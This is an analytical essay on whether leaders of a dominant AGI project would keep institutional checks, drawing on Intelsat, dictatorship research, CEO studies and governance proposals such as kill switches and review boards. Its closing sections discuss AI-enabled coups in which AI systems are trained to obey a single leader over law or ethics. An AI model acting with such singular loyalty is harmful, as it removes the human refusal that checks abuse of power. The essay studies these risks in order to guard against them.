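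The winner gives up some gains now for larger ones later. Rules that it writes at the height of its power may still benefit it after that power declines, and if other states accept them, it needs fewer threats and bribes to uphold them. The other states can tolerate losing a dispute because the rules limit what the winner can take from them. Ikenberry, quoted in a review by Roland (2003), writes that a stable order has "low returns to power and high returns to institutions".

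Ikenberry finds this strategy in the settlements of 1815, 1919 and, above all, 1945. Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the creation of the United Nations, NATO, the Bretton Woods financial institutions and a security treaty with Japan. He argues that democracies are better at such bargains because other states can see and influence how they make decisions. In 1815 a proposed general security guarantee failed largely because undemocratic states could not bind themselves. The clearest example was Russia, where the tsar's foreign policy was personal and eccentric. An AGI project that made its decisions in secret would have the same trouble reassuring others, even if it signed treaties.

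Ikenberry also expects a bigger gap in power to make a bargain easier, because the leading state can offer more and the weaker ones have more to fear without a deal. That may hold for a dominant AGI project up to a point. But he argues that a leading state restrains itself partly because it wants an order that will outlast its advantage, and a project that expected its lead to keep growing would not have that reason.

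### How far the United States bound itself

The United States gave up less after 1945 than this account may suggest. Ikenberry himself writes that it tried to lock other states into the new institutions while leaving itself "as unencumbered as possible", although he thinks the institutions inevitably limited it too. Schweller's *The Problem of International Order Revisited* praises Ikenberry's book but is sceptical of its central idea of binding institutions.

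The rules partly support the sceptics. The United States has a veto in the UN Security Council and enough votes in the International Monetary Fund to block its most important decisions. In 1971 President Nixon, without consulting America's allies, stopped converting foreign governments' dollars into gold, which had been a basis of the postwar monetary system. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq without the Security Council's authorisation. In *Reflections on After victory*, Ikenberry (2019) reconsiders his argument in light of the Iraq War and the rise of China.

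America's recent treatment of its allies is a harder test. In 2025 it raised tariffs on most of them and pressed Denmark, a NATO member, to give up Greenland. The European Union accepted a 15% tariff on most of its exports instead of retaliating. Japan accepted a similar rate and promised $550 billion of investment. The institutions did not stop the United States, and its allies made concessions partly because they relied on it for defence.

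But the allies also began to rely on it less. In 2025 the European Union created a €150 billion loan programme for buying weapons, mostly from European manufacturers. Such changes take years to hurt the country that provoked them, and by then the president responsible may have left office. In the repeated game, a leader with a short term may have a much lower d than the country. The leaders of a dominant AGI project might expect to stay in charge longer, but they would worry about lost allies only if those allies could still affect them.

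### Intelsat

The United States led in satellite technology but accepted shared control of Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States had the money and technology to build the network alone. It committed to a joint system before consulting its partners, and without serious pressure from them.

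The American government's main motive was competition with the Soviet Union, which had launched the first satellite and sent the first person into space. It wanted a quick success that would also win over developing countries, and a system imposed by the United States would have made poor propaganda. It also wanted to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, which had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. It needed some foreign help because other countries had to build or permit ground stations, and each had an equal vote on which radio frequencies to reserve for space. In testimony for the American telecommunications agency, Gleason adds that Intelsat spread the financial risk among telephone operators.

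The first agreement, which the United States signed in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia, gave each member votes in proportion to its share of the costs. The negotiators based these shares on expected telephone traffic. Under the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, which the UK Foreign Office printed in 1966, the United States started with 61% of the votes, Britain with 8.4%, and France and West Germany with 6.1% each. New members could receive at most 17% in total, which would reduce the founders' shares proportionally. The American share could therefore never fall below about 50.6%, which was enough to win any ordinary vote.

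Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, launches and the choice of satellite, required at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had. At the start, the United States was the largest member with 61 votes, so these decisions needed 73.5. The other members had only 39 votes between them and could not pass any of these decisions without the United States. Even with the 8.5 votes held by Canada, Australia and Japan, the United States had only 69.5 and still needed some European support.

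If the committee failed to agree within 60 days on certain urgent matters, such as launches, the required margin fell from 12.5 to 8.5. The United States could then go ahead with just those three allies, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them. Forethought reports that, in practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

These terms were temporary, and the treaty required the United States to convene a conference on permanent ones. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans accepted a weak position in return for the chance to renegotiate once they were stronger. The United States wanted control early on, when it could choose a type of satellite that suited poor countries and its own military.

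A weakness of the promise to renegotiate was that the temporary terms remained in force until permanent ones replaced them, and permanent ones required the approval of members holding two-thirds of the cost shares. The United States held more than half, so it could have blocked every proposal. It tried to prolong the temporary terms, and the permanent ones took effect in February 1973, three years later than the treaty had intended. But it accepted them, even though they greatly reduced its power.

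The permanent treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (published by the United Nations in 1981), capped each board member's share of the votes at 40%. An important decision needed either four members with two-thirds of the votes or all but three members, whatever their votes. The United States could still block the first route by itself, but it needed at least three other members to block the second. It also lost day-to-day control in February 1979, when Comsat, the private company Congress had created to represent it, ceased to be the system's manager, a role it had held from the beginning, according to Whalen's *Aerosat, A Case Study of Failure*.

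In return, the United States got most of what it wanted. The network covered the world by July 1969, and GAO, the audit office of Congress, reports that 500 million people watched the moon landing that month as a result. A rival Soviet system opened in 1971 but stayed small, while Intelsat kept a near-monopoly of international satellite communications for more than a decade. American companies also did very well, since in the early 1970s the United States supplied 52% of Intelsat's capital and received 92% of its spending.

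Outside Intelsat, the United States was much less willing to share. It refused to launch foreign communications satellites that were not part of the single global system, and according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, NASA turned down a French and German request on these grounds. American officials later softened, and NASA stressed in a paper that Europeans must feel like "partners and not puppets". By then, the American attempt to keep a monopoly had helped push Europe to develop its own launchers. Europe approved the Ariane rocket in 1973, and it eventually took most of the commercial launch market.

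Intelsat's member governments privatised it in 2001. By then the Cold War was over, and commercial satellites and undersea cables did much of the same work. A U.S. Senate report argued that a government-run organisation with special privileges no longer made sense in a competitive market. The United States had shared control for decades, but its support depended on interests that eventually disappeared.

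### Reassuring the countries left out

An AGI project would have to consider countries outside it as well as its members. Forethought warns that countries afraid of living under a world government might steal the model's weights, neglect safety to catch up, or attack the project's data centres. It recommends giving these countries large benefits from AGI and credible reassurances that the project will respect their sovereignty.

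A rough calculation shows when sharing the proceeds would serve the project's interests. Suppose the project is worth 1,000 to its members and there is a 20% chance that excluded countries will destroy it, so its expected value is 800. If giving those countries a tenth of the proceeds reduced that chance to 5%, the members could expect 855 (95% of the remaining 900). But if better defences reduced the chance to 2% without any sharing, the members could expect 980. Sharing would then no longer serve their interests, because it would leave them with at most 900.

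Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes, as a best guess, an "Intelsat for AGI". The United States would hold 52% of the equity and eight other founding countries 15% between them. Other countries and companies could buy 23%, but companies would get no votes. The remaining 10% would go to all countries that agree to stop training the most advanced models. Those outside the project would also get cheap but restricted access to the AI, trade in AI products, and a promise that the project will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refuse would lose all AI-related trade.

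Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that giving other countries real influence over a few decisions would secure most of the benefits of an international project, and that the United States would be more likely to accept this than a broader sharing of power. Under its proposal, the United States could decide most questions alone, but choosing the AI's goals, deploying it or releasing its weights would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

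Like the first Intelsat treaty, this one would be temporary. The members would agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. But Intelsat's weaker members expected to be stronger by the time they renegotiated, whereas AGI could leave the United States far stronger. The United States now depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its chips, but it may not need them once it has enough chips or can make its own.

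Forethought therefore includes physical protections. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founding country would have access to kill switches for all of them. If the technology allowed, each founder would also hold an encrypted part of the model's weights, and using the weights would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. These measures could still work when a promise had lost its value, as long as the United States could not disable the switches or train another model elsewhere.

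The founders' switches would do less for countries outside the project, which would have none of their own and would have to hope that at least one founder would take a risk to protect them. A country with nuclear weapons might feel safer if it kept them and could verify that the project was not building something to disable them. A poor country without nuclear weapons could be given a share of the profits and still have no way to stop the project from taking it back.

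### Manufacturing legitimacy without restraint

Legitimacy is a belief, so a ruler may be able to produce it without accepting the real limits treated as necessary so far. Guriev and Treisman (2015), in *How Modern Dictators Survive*, argue that many recent autocrats have done this, including Alberto Fujimori in Peru, Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore and Viktor Orbán in Hungary. Such leaders hold elections and use relatively little violence, but manipulate information so that the public believes they govern well.

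In Guriev and Treisman's model, a dictator is either competent or incompetent. A small elite knows which, but most citizens have to judge from their living standards, state propaganda and whatever the elite tells them through independent media. If they conclude that the dictator is incompetent, they overthrow him. He can prevent this by spending money on propaganda, bribes to keep the elite quiet, censorship of its messages or police to put down a revolt.

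Propaganda can work even when citizens know that a ruler has a reason to lie. An incompetent ruler has to spend money to fake the evidence of competence that a competent one can show for free, and he sometimes prefers to spend it on other things. A convincing display is therefore real but imperfect evidence of competence. An incompetent ruler who survives long enough may even gain a better reputation while living standards fall.

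In this model, a dictator usually turns to large-scale repression only when other methods have failed, so citizens who see it conclude that he is incompetent. This may explain why such rulers hide their part in killings. Fujimori's intelligence chief bribed television stations with millions of dollars to slant their coverage. In Turkey, economic growth fell from 7.8% in 2010 to 0.8% in 2012, and the number of journalists in jail rose from 4 to 49.

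A ruler pays for manipulation with money taken from citizens' incomes or public services, and citizens notice the loss. A large enough economic shock exposes an incompetent ruler despite the manipulation. Development also makes manipulation more expensive, since a larger educated elite is harder to bribe or silence. These limits give a ruler some reason to govern well, but they do not require him to accept a court or parliament that could stop him.

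A project that had automated most of the economy could pay for propaganda and raise living standards at the same time. Citizens might credit its leaders with growth that almost any leader with the same AI would have achieved. AI could also write persuasive messages for each citizen and read everything the elite published, at far lower cost than human propagandists and censors.

Manipulation also weakens the incentive to keep promises, because it makes breaches harder to discover. Suppose a project would lose trust worth 90 if others discovered a particular breach, but the chance of discovery is only one in ten. The expected loss from that breach is then 9. A project that controlled the news could therefore value its reputation highly and still break promises in secret.

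Foreign governments would be harder to fool than citizens. They have their own intelligence services and perhaps their own AI, and they could lose their independence if they misjudged the project, so they are more like the informed elite in Guriev and Treisman's model. The project could still try to bribe them, or their leaders personally. If that failed, it would have to let them verify its restraint, for example by allowing their inspectors into its data centres.

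## Independent review and insurance against leaders' mistakes

Leaders who need nobody's trust or obedience can still be wrong. They might give an AI system control of the data centres without noticing a flaw in it, or attack another country because of a false report. Most of the evidence on how much leaders gain from a check against such mistakes (the error value, pH) comes from dictators and chief executives, who can largely choose whose advice they hear.

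### Why some dictators allow a freer press

A dictator can't watch all his officials. A governor who steals from the road budget will report that the roads are fine, and the dictator can't reward honest governors unless he knows who they are. *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, 2009) argues that this is why some dictators tolerate newspapers they dislike. Journalists find out which officials are corrupt or incompetent, the dictator dismisses those officials, and the rest work harder.

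He could use a secret service instead. *Media Freedom, Bureaucratic Incentives, and the Resource Curse* (Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, 2007), an earlier version of the theory, includes this alternative. But a secret service is a single organisation, and a corrupt governor can offer it a share of the money in return for a favourable report. It is harder to buy the silence of many independent newspapers. The drawback is that citizens read newspapers too, and people who learn that many others are also angry with the government can more easily act together against it.

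Whether free media are worth this risk depends on where the dictator's money comes from. Suppose he collects 100 in taxes when officials are lazy and 120 when they work hard. Free media would make them work hard, but would also create a 10% chance that citizens overthrow him and he gets nothing. With free media he can expect 108 (90% of 120) instead of 100, so he allows them. Suppose he also receives 200 from oil, however badly his officials work. He can then expect 288 (90% of 320) with free media and 300 with censorship, so he censors. Hard-working officials would still bring in an extra 20, but he would lose much more in a revolt. With these numbers, he switches to censorship once his oil income exceeds 80.

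Egorov and his co-authors tested the prediction on panel data, which follow many countries over several years. They used country fixed effects, comparing each country with itself as its oil wealth changed, so permanent differences such as geography or colonial history can't explain the result. They found that media were less free in oil-rich economies, and that the effect was especially strong in non-democracies. The result held when they controlled for economic development, the level of democracy, and the size of the country and its government. Something else that changed with oil wealth could still explain it. The data also measure only how free the media were, so the dictators' reasons remain an inference.

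A dictator who allows independent review out of self-interest wants to hear about his officials' mistakes, but not necessarily his own. He can let journalists write about a corrupt governor but jail them for questioning a war he ordered. The head of an AGI project might likewise welcome an auditor who finds security holes the engineers left, but resent one who asks whether the project should deploy its new model at all.

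Many dictators do without good information even about their officials. *The Political Economics of Nondemocracy*, Egorov and Sonin's survey of research on dictatorship, describes rulers who try to stay in power by giving loyalists posts that require competence and by restricting the media, even though restricting it makes government less efficient.

### How a frightened dictator ends up with bad advice

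Disastrous decisions are common even in dictatorships with councils, experts and professional staff. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) gives several examples. Nicholas II took Russia into the First World War, which led to a revolution and the execution of his whole family. Argentina's junta invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, lost, and soon fell from power. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Vladimir Putin ignored military and foreign-policy experts unless they fully supported the war. He had also given high government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards.

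Egorov and Sonin argue that a dictator who fears losing power deliberately chooses less competent advisers. In their model, a leader who faces an opponent doesn't know whether his own position is vulnerable. He can choose a safe policy, which keeps him in power at some loss, or a risky one, which avoids that loss but brings him down if he is vulnerable. An adviser receives a signal about the danger and reports it to him. The more competent the adviser, the more often the signal is right.

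The adviser can also lie. If he sees danger and says there is none, the leader chooses the risky policy, and the opponent may win and reward the adviser. But if the signal was wrong, the leader survives, finds out about the lie and punishes him. An adviser who has seen danger therefore betrays the leader only when the opponent's reward is greater than

w + (w + π) · (1 − q)(1 − θ) / (qθ)

Here w is the adviser's wage for honesty, π is the punishment for lying, q is the probability that the leader is vulnerable, and θ is the probability that the adviser's signal is right. This threshold falls as θ rises, because a more competent adviser is more certain that the leader is in danger, so he fears punishment less and needs a smaller reward.

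For illustration, let w be 1, π be 9 and q be 25%. Suppose the opponent's possible rewards follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 3, so small rewards are more common than large ones. The table compares two advisers.

| | Adviser who is right 80% of the time | Adviser who is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Reward above which he betrays the leader | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| Chance that he hides a danger he has seen | 6% | 24% |
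| Chance that the leader loses power | 6.2% | 7.8% |
| How often the leader pays for the safe policy | 33% | 23% |

The better adviser spares the leader many unnecessary precautions but makes him slightly more likely to lose power. With these numbers, the leader prefers the better adviser only if losing power would be less than about six times as bad for him as the safe policy. If losing power means death, he will probably choose the worse adviser.

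Repression raises the stakes of losing power. A leader who executes a defeated opponent faces fewer challenges for a while, but he gains a reputation for killing rivals. Whoever defeats him will then execute him too, because leaving him alive would be dangerous. With more to lose, he appoints less competent but more loyal people, who give him worse advice on everything, including matters that don't directly threaten his rule. Egorov and Sonin think this led to the historical disasters, in which the dictators' inner circles failed to warn them rather than betraying them.

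In the model, this pattern can always continue from one ruler to the next, because a leader who expects his successor to kill him whatever he does has no reason to spare anyone. Under some conditions a peaceful pattern is also possible, in which leaders can survive losing power and so have less reason to fear competent advisers. In nineteenth-century Mexico, for instance, 17 of the 54 leaders held office more than once, so losing it often did not end a career.

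Egorov and Sonin chose cases for their bad outcomes, so the cases illustrate the theory but can't show how often dictators make such mistakes. Some of the decisions also looked more reasonable at the time. The Argentine junta, for example, had grounds to expect a muted British response. Democracies can make similar mistakes, as the United States did when it badly underestimated the cost of occupying Iraq.

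If the theory is right, the leader of an AGI project would get better advice if losing his position didn't also mean losing his freedom or his life. Chile's constitution gave Pinochet some protection of this kind by letting him remain army commander. A council may also help. Each member is less likely to attempt a betrayal because the others might not join in, so the leader can risk appointing more competent people than he would choose as a single adviser. But Egorov and Sonin find that even with a council, a leader with more to lose chooses less competent members.

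### What happens when one person decides

An unchecked leader can be dangerous even with average judgment. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz showed that groups tend to produce less extreme results than individuals, because their members don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose someone approves 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. If a second person with the same record must also approve, and the two judge independently, they will pass 64% of the good plans and only 4% of the bad ones. The second person rejects a fifth of the good plans the first approved, and four-fifths of the bad ones.

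Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005), in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, tested this idea on 336 large American companies between 1992 and 1999. They treated chief executives as more powerful if they had founded the company, were the only manager on the board, or also held the other top titles. Founders had the clearest effect. When a founder was in charge, the part of a company's monthly share return that market movements did not explain was on average 18.5% larger, up or down. A separate test found that returns varied about 22% more over the whole period at companies run by founders. Being the only manager on the board made a difference of about 4.6% in the first test and no statistically clear difference in the second.

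The powerful chief executives were not clearly worse on average. Companies run by their founders were more profitable and had higher market values relative to their assets. But the sample came from the 500 largest American companies in 1998, so it left out any that a founder had already ruined. Adams and colleagues also found that a chief executive's power mattered mainly in industries that give managers a lot of discretion, and had almost no effect on how much share returns varied in other industries. The leaders of a dominant AGI project would have more discretion than any of these chief executives, since neither competitors nor regulators could restrict them.

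National leaders can do damage on a much larger scale, but their influence is hard to separate from luck, partly because a bad economy can itself bring down a government. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoided this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. The timing of these deaths had nothing to do with the economy, so any unusual change in growth afterwards probably reflected the change of leader.

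Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before and after each leader's death, and found larger changes than chance would explain. They estimated that replacing an average leader with one who is one standard deviation better (better than about five leaders in six) adds at least 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. The figure was 2.1 points among autocrats, while the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. When they repeated the test for dates five or six years before the deaths, they found no unusual changes in growth.

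An effect of 2.1 points is very large. Suppose an economy would grow by 3% a year under an average autocrat. After 20 years, it would be 2.7 times its original size under an autocrat one standard deviation better than average, but only 1.2 times under one a standard deviation worse. China's growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% after his death. Mozambique's economy was shrinking by 7.7% a year before Samora Machel's death and has grown by 2.4% a year since.

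The deaths of autocrats did not generally bring such dramatic improvements. Jones and Olken's first draft (2003) reported that growth tended to rise substantially after an autocrat died, but in the 2005 version the average rise is only 0.4 percentage points. The average change after all 57 deaths is almost exactly zero. Like the chief executives in Adams and colleagues' study, unchecked rulers produced a wider range of results but were not worse on average.

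Among autocrats, the effect was strongest in countries without political parties or a legislature. This fits the idea that involving other people prevents extreme decisions, but doesn't prove it. Autocracies also differ from democracies in how leaders gain and lose power, and Jones and Olken acknowledge that they can't easily separate these influences.

Easterly and Pennings challenge the contrast between autocracies and democracies in *Leader Value Added*. They find that few individual leaders had a statistically significant effect on growth, and that such leaders were no more common in non-democracies. They also find that average growth during a leader's time in office is largely useless as a measure of the leader's contribution, so the figures for Mao and Machel are weak evidence about either man.

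Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, shuffled the order in which each country's leaders had served, kept the length of each leader's time in office, and checked whether the real order explained growth better than the shuffled ones. This method accounts for long booms and slumps that make whoever is in office look good or bad. Their results support Jones and Olken's finding that leaders influence growth, and do so more in autocracies.

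But when Berry and Fowler applied the same method to companies, they found little evidence that chief executives affect performance. This makes the results of Adams and colleagues less secure, but doesn't contradict them directly, because Berry and Fowler asked whether chief executives in general make a difference, while Adams and colleagues compared powerful ones with weaker ones. Brahma and Economou reviewed the research and found it divided on how a chief executive's power affects the way companies are governed.

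An investor who owned shares in all 336 companies could ignore most of this variation, because one founder's success would make up for another's failure. The citizens of a country can't spread their risk this way. The people who depend on a dominant AGI project and the project's leaders couldn't either, because there would be only one such project.

### What a leader with nearly everything has to lose

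People buy insurance when a loss would hurt them more than the premium. A leader who already has almost everything he wants is in a similar position, because a blunder can destroy all of it while a bold success can add little.

On a scale where 0 means losing everything and 100 means having everything a leader could want, a leader who is still a contender has 10 and the leader of a dominant project has 99. Each considers bold plans, nine in ten of which are good. A good plan takes either leader to 100, and a bad one takes him to 0. Like the person in the earlier example, each leader approves 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. Each can also require approval from an independent reviewer who approves good and bad plans at the same rates as the leader.

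| | Contender with 10 | Dominant leader with 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a good plan | 90 | 1 |
| Loss from a bad plan | 10 | 99 |
| Expected change per proposed plan, deciding alone | +64.6 | −1.26 |
| Expected change per proposed plan, with a reviewer | +51.8 | +0.18 |

The contender does better without the reviewer, who would block too many good plans. For the dominant leader, the same reviewer turns an expected loss into a small expected gain. The reviewer lowers the chance of a disaster from 2% to 0.4% for each proposed plan, which makes the error value 1.58 (1.6% of 99). The leader loses only 0.14 per proposed plan from blocked good plans, because each of those was worth just 1. If this is right, leaders should want more review as their power grows, even though they need other people less.

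A dominant leader could also avoid the risk by rejecting every bold plan, which would leave him only slightly worse off than using the reviewer. This is harder in an AGI project, where inaction can also be risky. Its leaders would have to decide whether to replace one generation of AI systems with the next, and keeping the old one could be dangerous too if it had a flaw, so they would still need good judgement.

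The calculation also assumes that the leader's ambitions are limited. A leader who wanted to settle other star systems as quickly as possible might regard control of the Earth as only 10% of what he could have, and would then reason like the contender.

This argument also assumes that a blunder would ruin the leader himself. Mao's Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China rapidly, led to mass famine between 1958 and 1962. He nearly lost his political pre-eminence over it, but he survived. A ruler who can survive such a disaster has much less reason to insure against it than the people who would starve.

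Finally, the reviewer has to be independent. If the reviewer always made the same mistakes as the leader, the two would together approve 20% of bad plans, the same share as the leader alone. Leaders who choose reviewers for their loyalty or similar thinking may delay their decisions and get little protection in return.

### Who wants the insurance

Colleagues often have more reason than the leader to want a check. Suppose a successful gamble would bring the leader fame worth 5 to him and nothing to his colleagues, while each of them, including the leader, would lose 99 if it failed. The gamble is worthwhile for him if the chance of failure is below about 4.8%, but any chance of failure makes it a bad bet for his colleagues. Nicholas II's decision to go to war led to the near-total destruction of the Russian elite, most of whom had no say in it.

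But colleagues usually can't impose a check on a leader who doesn't want one. He may also doubt their motives, and he often has most reason to fear those who know most about his mistakes. In Egorov and Sonin's model, the leader doesn't know which advisers would do well under his successor, and a colleague who asks for an independent review might be preparing to replace him.

An overconfident leader will use too little independent review even if he cares only about his own safety. In the example above, one plan in ten was bad. If the dominant leader believes that only one in a hundred is bad, he expects to do equally well with or without the reviewer. If he thinks his plans are even better than that, he will dismiss the reviewer, although the reviewer would actually prevent about eleven times as much loss as it causes.

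Power can encourage this kind of mistake. Outlook Business' *The flip side of star CEOs* summarises research by David Larcker and Brian Tayan, who find that a powerful chief executive is less inhibited and can become overconfident. A leader without reviewers also learns less about his errors. If his advisers are too loyal or too incompetent to point them out, he concludes that he rarely makes any, so the leaders who most need review may be the least likely to think they need it.

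The best time to set up independent review is before anyone has this much power. A project's founders might agree that whoever ends up in charge will need a reviewer, especially if they don't yet know who that will be. The eventual leader could still abolish the review, but he would have to do it openly and explain to his colleagues why he no longer needs a protection he once thought any leader would need.

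### From wanting advice to accepting a veto

The reviewer in these calculations could block a plan, but a veto adds something to advice only when the leader has heard the objection and still wants to go ahead. At that moment he thinks the reviewer is wrong, so he sees no benefit in the veto. He would agree to it in advance only if he expected his later judgement to be worse than his present one, as people do when they hand a friend their car keys before a party. A leader might foresee that he will be exhausted in a crisis or that years of flattery will affect him, but he has to take that possibility seriously while he still feels capable.

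A veto is more dangerous to the leader than advice is. Suppose that advice alone would reduce the chance of ruin from 5% to 2%, and that a veto would reduce it to 1%. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance the veto's holder will use it to force him out. If he regards losing his position as no better than ruin, this risk outweighs the extra percentage point of protection, so he will take the advice and refuse the veto. Colleagues who expected to keep their jobs under a new leader would still want him to accept the veto.

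Egorov and Sonin observe that a ruler who relies on information that only someone else has is in effect sharing power with that person. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual influence over the decision. If only one team in a project understood a model's flaws, its report might settle whether the project deployed the model. The team would keep that influence only while the leader couldn't get the same information elsewhere, for instance from AI. The leader could also replace the team, and its members would know that when they wrote their reports.

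A formal right to block decisions can be weaker than it looks, because a board that hears only the leader's account of a plan will find few reasons to reject it. Adams and colleagues found that a company's performance varied just as much whether or not its chief executive had helped to choose the directors. They suggest that outside directors may have little influence because they depend on the chief executive for information about the company.

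The evidence that leaders seek advice out of self-interest is better than the evidence that they accept vetoes for that reason. Dictators with little oil seem to tolerate freer media for the sake of better government, but newspapers can't block a dictator's decisions. Jones and Olken's results suggest that parties and legislatures may limit the effects of bad rulers, but not that the rulers wanted those limits. The English crown accepted Parliament's control over its debts because it needed money, and Chile's commanders had vetoes because each led an armed service. No ruler in either case agreed to a veto simply to protect himself from his own mistakes.

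### Review bodies for a government AGI project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance to propose review bodies for an AGI project under the direct control of the US government. Most would give advice, but some could stop the project's work.

| Body or procedure | What it would do | Power |
|---|---|---|
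| Reports from technical teams | Tell the leadership about risks at regular intervals, after set increases in computation, and whenever a model shows one of a list of capabilities | Advisory |
| Risk monitoring team | Estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each stage of development | Advisory |
| Internal audit | Examine how well the project manages its risks | Advisory |
| Dissent channel | Let staff raise safety concerns through a representative, so that they can remain anonymous | Advisory, but someone must resolve the dispute |
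| Emergency pause | Let technical staff, as well as leaders, halt development | Binding during the pause |
| Board of technical experts | Approve or reject major steps, such as training a new model or giving AI systems more permissions | Binding |

Self-interested leaders would have good reason to keep most of the advisory bodies. The risk monitoring team would be separate from the risk managers, who might be tempted to underestimate the risks. Technical teams would report dangerous capabilities to the leadership, the auditors and the risk monitors, so no single manager could easily suppress the reports. Anyone hiding a problem would have to win over several groups instead of one, which would address the weakness that makes a secret service unreliable in Egorov, Guriev and Sonin's theory.

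Fast warnings would also be in the leaders' interest. Hastings-Woodhouse uses CRITIC as a model. The American government set up this system in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. By 1979, any government official could write a warning, but only the National Security Agency could transmit it. An AGI project that copied this rule would again depend on one organisation to pass on warnings.

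The board is the most vulnerable part of the design. Its members would be experts who could judge the risks themselves, so they would depend less on the leader's account than ordinary company directors do. But Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board its legal authority, which would protect the board only while the project still obeyed Congress. If the project became strong enough to ignore the law, its leader could keep the experts as advisers and take away their veto. He would still get most of the useful information they provided, at least until they started telling him what he wanted to hear.

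An emergency pause might be easier to keep, especially if it had a time limit, which the proposal does not specify. If the leader could restart a training run a week after technical staff stopped it, the staff couldn't hold up the project indefinitely to win concessions or drive him out. He would therefore lose much less by accepting the pause than by accepting a permanent veto. The pause would also give him time to hear an objection before an irreversible step, although the leader of a project still racing a close rival might think even a week too long.

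## The view that checks lapse when cooperation is no longer needed

Most checks, such as an expert board's veto backed by Congress, depend on people whose cooperation a leader needs. If the leader abolishes a check, engineers may resign, soldiers may disobey or taxpayers may stop paying. AI might eventually do the work of all these people, and some researchers expect that a leader who no longer needs them will drop the checks they support. In the comparison R + pH > K, the value of cooperation, R, would fall to zero. Leaders would then keep a check only if its protection against their own mistakes, pH, outweighed the burden of keeping it, K.

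### Soldiers, officials and taxpayers

Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, bases this argument on the history of the state. The essay launched the blog of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, but it gives Ball's own views, not the company's. Ball argues that the modern state grew out of long bargaining between the owners of wealth, the holders of political power and everyone else. Ordinary people had bargaining power because the state depended on their labour. Soldiers and police officers used force on its behalf, officials carried out its decisions, and taxes on people's wages or produce funded it.

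AI could take over each of these roles. Autonomous weapons could fight wars and control crowds without people who might refuse orders. Data centres could produce the income that the state now takes from people's work, and AI could run much of the bureaucracy. Ball quotes Hume's remark that rulers have only opinion to support them, and suggests this may soon stop being true.

Elections and constitutions could survive this change without protecting anyone. Ball points out that people can lose control of their government while they still vote and a document still declares them free. The essay opens by quoting James Madison, a principal author of the American constitution, who doubted that "parchment barriers" could hold back "the encroaching spirit of power". Madison and his colleagues tried to set ambitious people against one another, so that each branch had a motive and the means to resist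 the others. If one branch controlled the AI, the others would still have the motive but might lose the means. Ball therefore wants to preserve a balance in which no small group can dominate the rest.

Historically, the argument is more convincing for soldiers than for taxpayers. Many rulers have governed peasants or slaves without their consent and taken their output by force. But they all needed a loyal minority to apply that force, and this minority could demand something in return, as Myerson's captains do. Replacing this minority would therefore free a ruler from the one group that even the harshest governments have had to satisfy.

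### Machines that obey one person

Replacing soldiers with machines helps a leader only if the machines obey that leader. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how AI systems might become loyal to a single person. This is harder to achieve with a human workforce, because leaders have to earn people's loyalty, and people's reluctance to carry out illegal or cruel orders has often restrained those in power. Established democracies rarely suffer military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

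Forethought describes three ways in which singular loyalty could arise without anyone planning a coup:

- An AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions as well, but managers argue that this would make it less productive.
- During a crisis with a rival country, an army buys robots that obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies what they should do when the two conflict.
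- A popular president fills the government with AI systems that give priority to presidential orders and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, but the courts let the plan go ahead.

In each case the leader has a respectable reason for wanting obedience. Heads of state usually command the armed forces, and chief executives are supposed to direct their companies. It is also hard to write a rule that would stop only the abuses. In a constitutional crisis, for instance, authorities may disagree about what is legal, and an AI system may not have enough information to decide between them. Forethought notes that existing military AI systems follow instructions and leave human operators responsible for obeying the law. An army that removed the operators would also remove this safeguard, unless it built another into the machines.

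A leader might be able to stage a coup after automating only a small part of the army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. A small automated force could therefore leave the remaining soldiers with much less to gain by refusing. After a successful coup, the leader could also replace the people who helped.

Automation could instead make unlawful orders harder to carry out. Soldiers may give in to fear or bribery, but machines that reliably refused illegal orders would never join a coup. Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law, requiring several officials to approve important military orders, and using AI from more than one developer to design weapons. Under these rules, no one person could command enough force to do without the cooperation of others. But someone has to insist on these rules before the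 army depends on the machines. Otherwise, a leader who controlled both the machines and their training could remove any tendency to refuse.

### What oil income does to a government

Some governments have had large incomes from oil, which takes relatively few workers to produce, so they could pay their bills without taxing everyone else. Many researchers believe that this makes rulers less accountable, a problem they call the political *resource curse*. The *intelligence curse* is the corresponding fear about AI, which no government has yet used to replace its people. If governments and companies earned their money from AI, they would no longer profit from educating people, keeping them healthy or paying them well, and might stop doing so. Forethought adds that people who had lost their economic importance would be less able to resist a coup.

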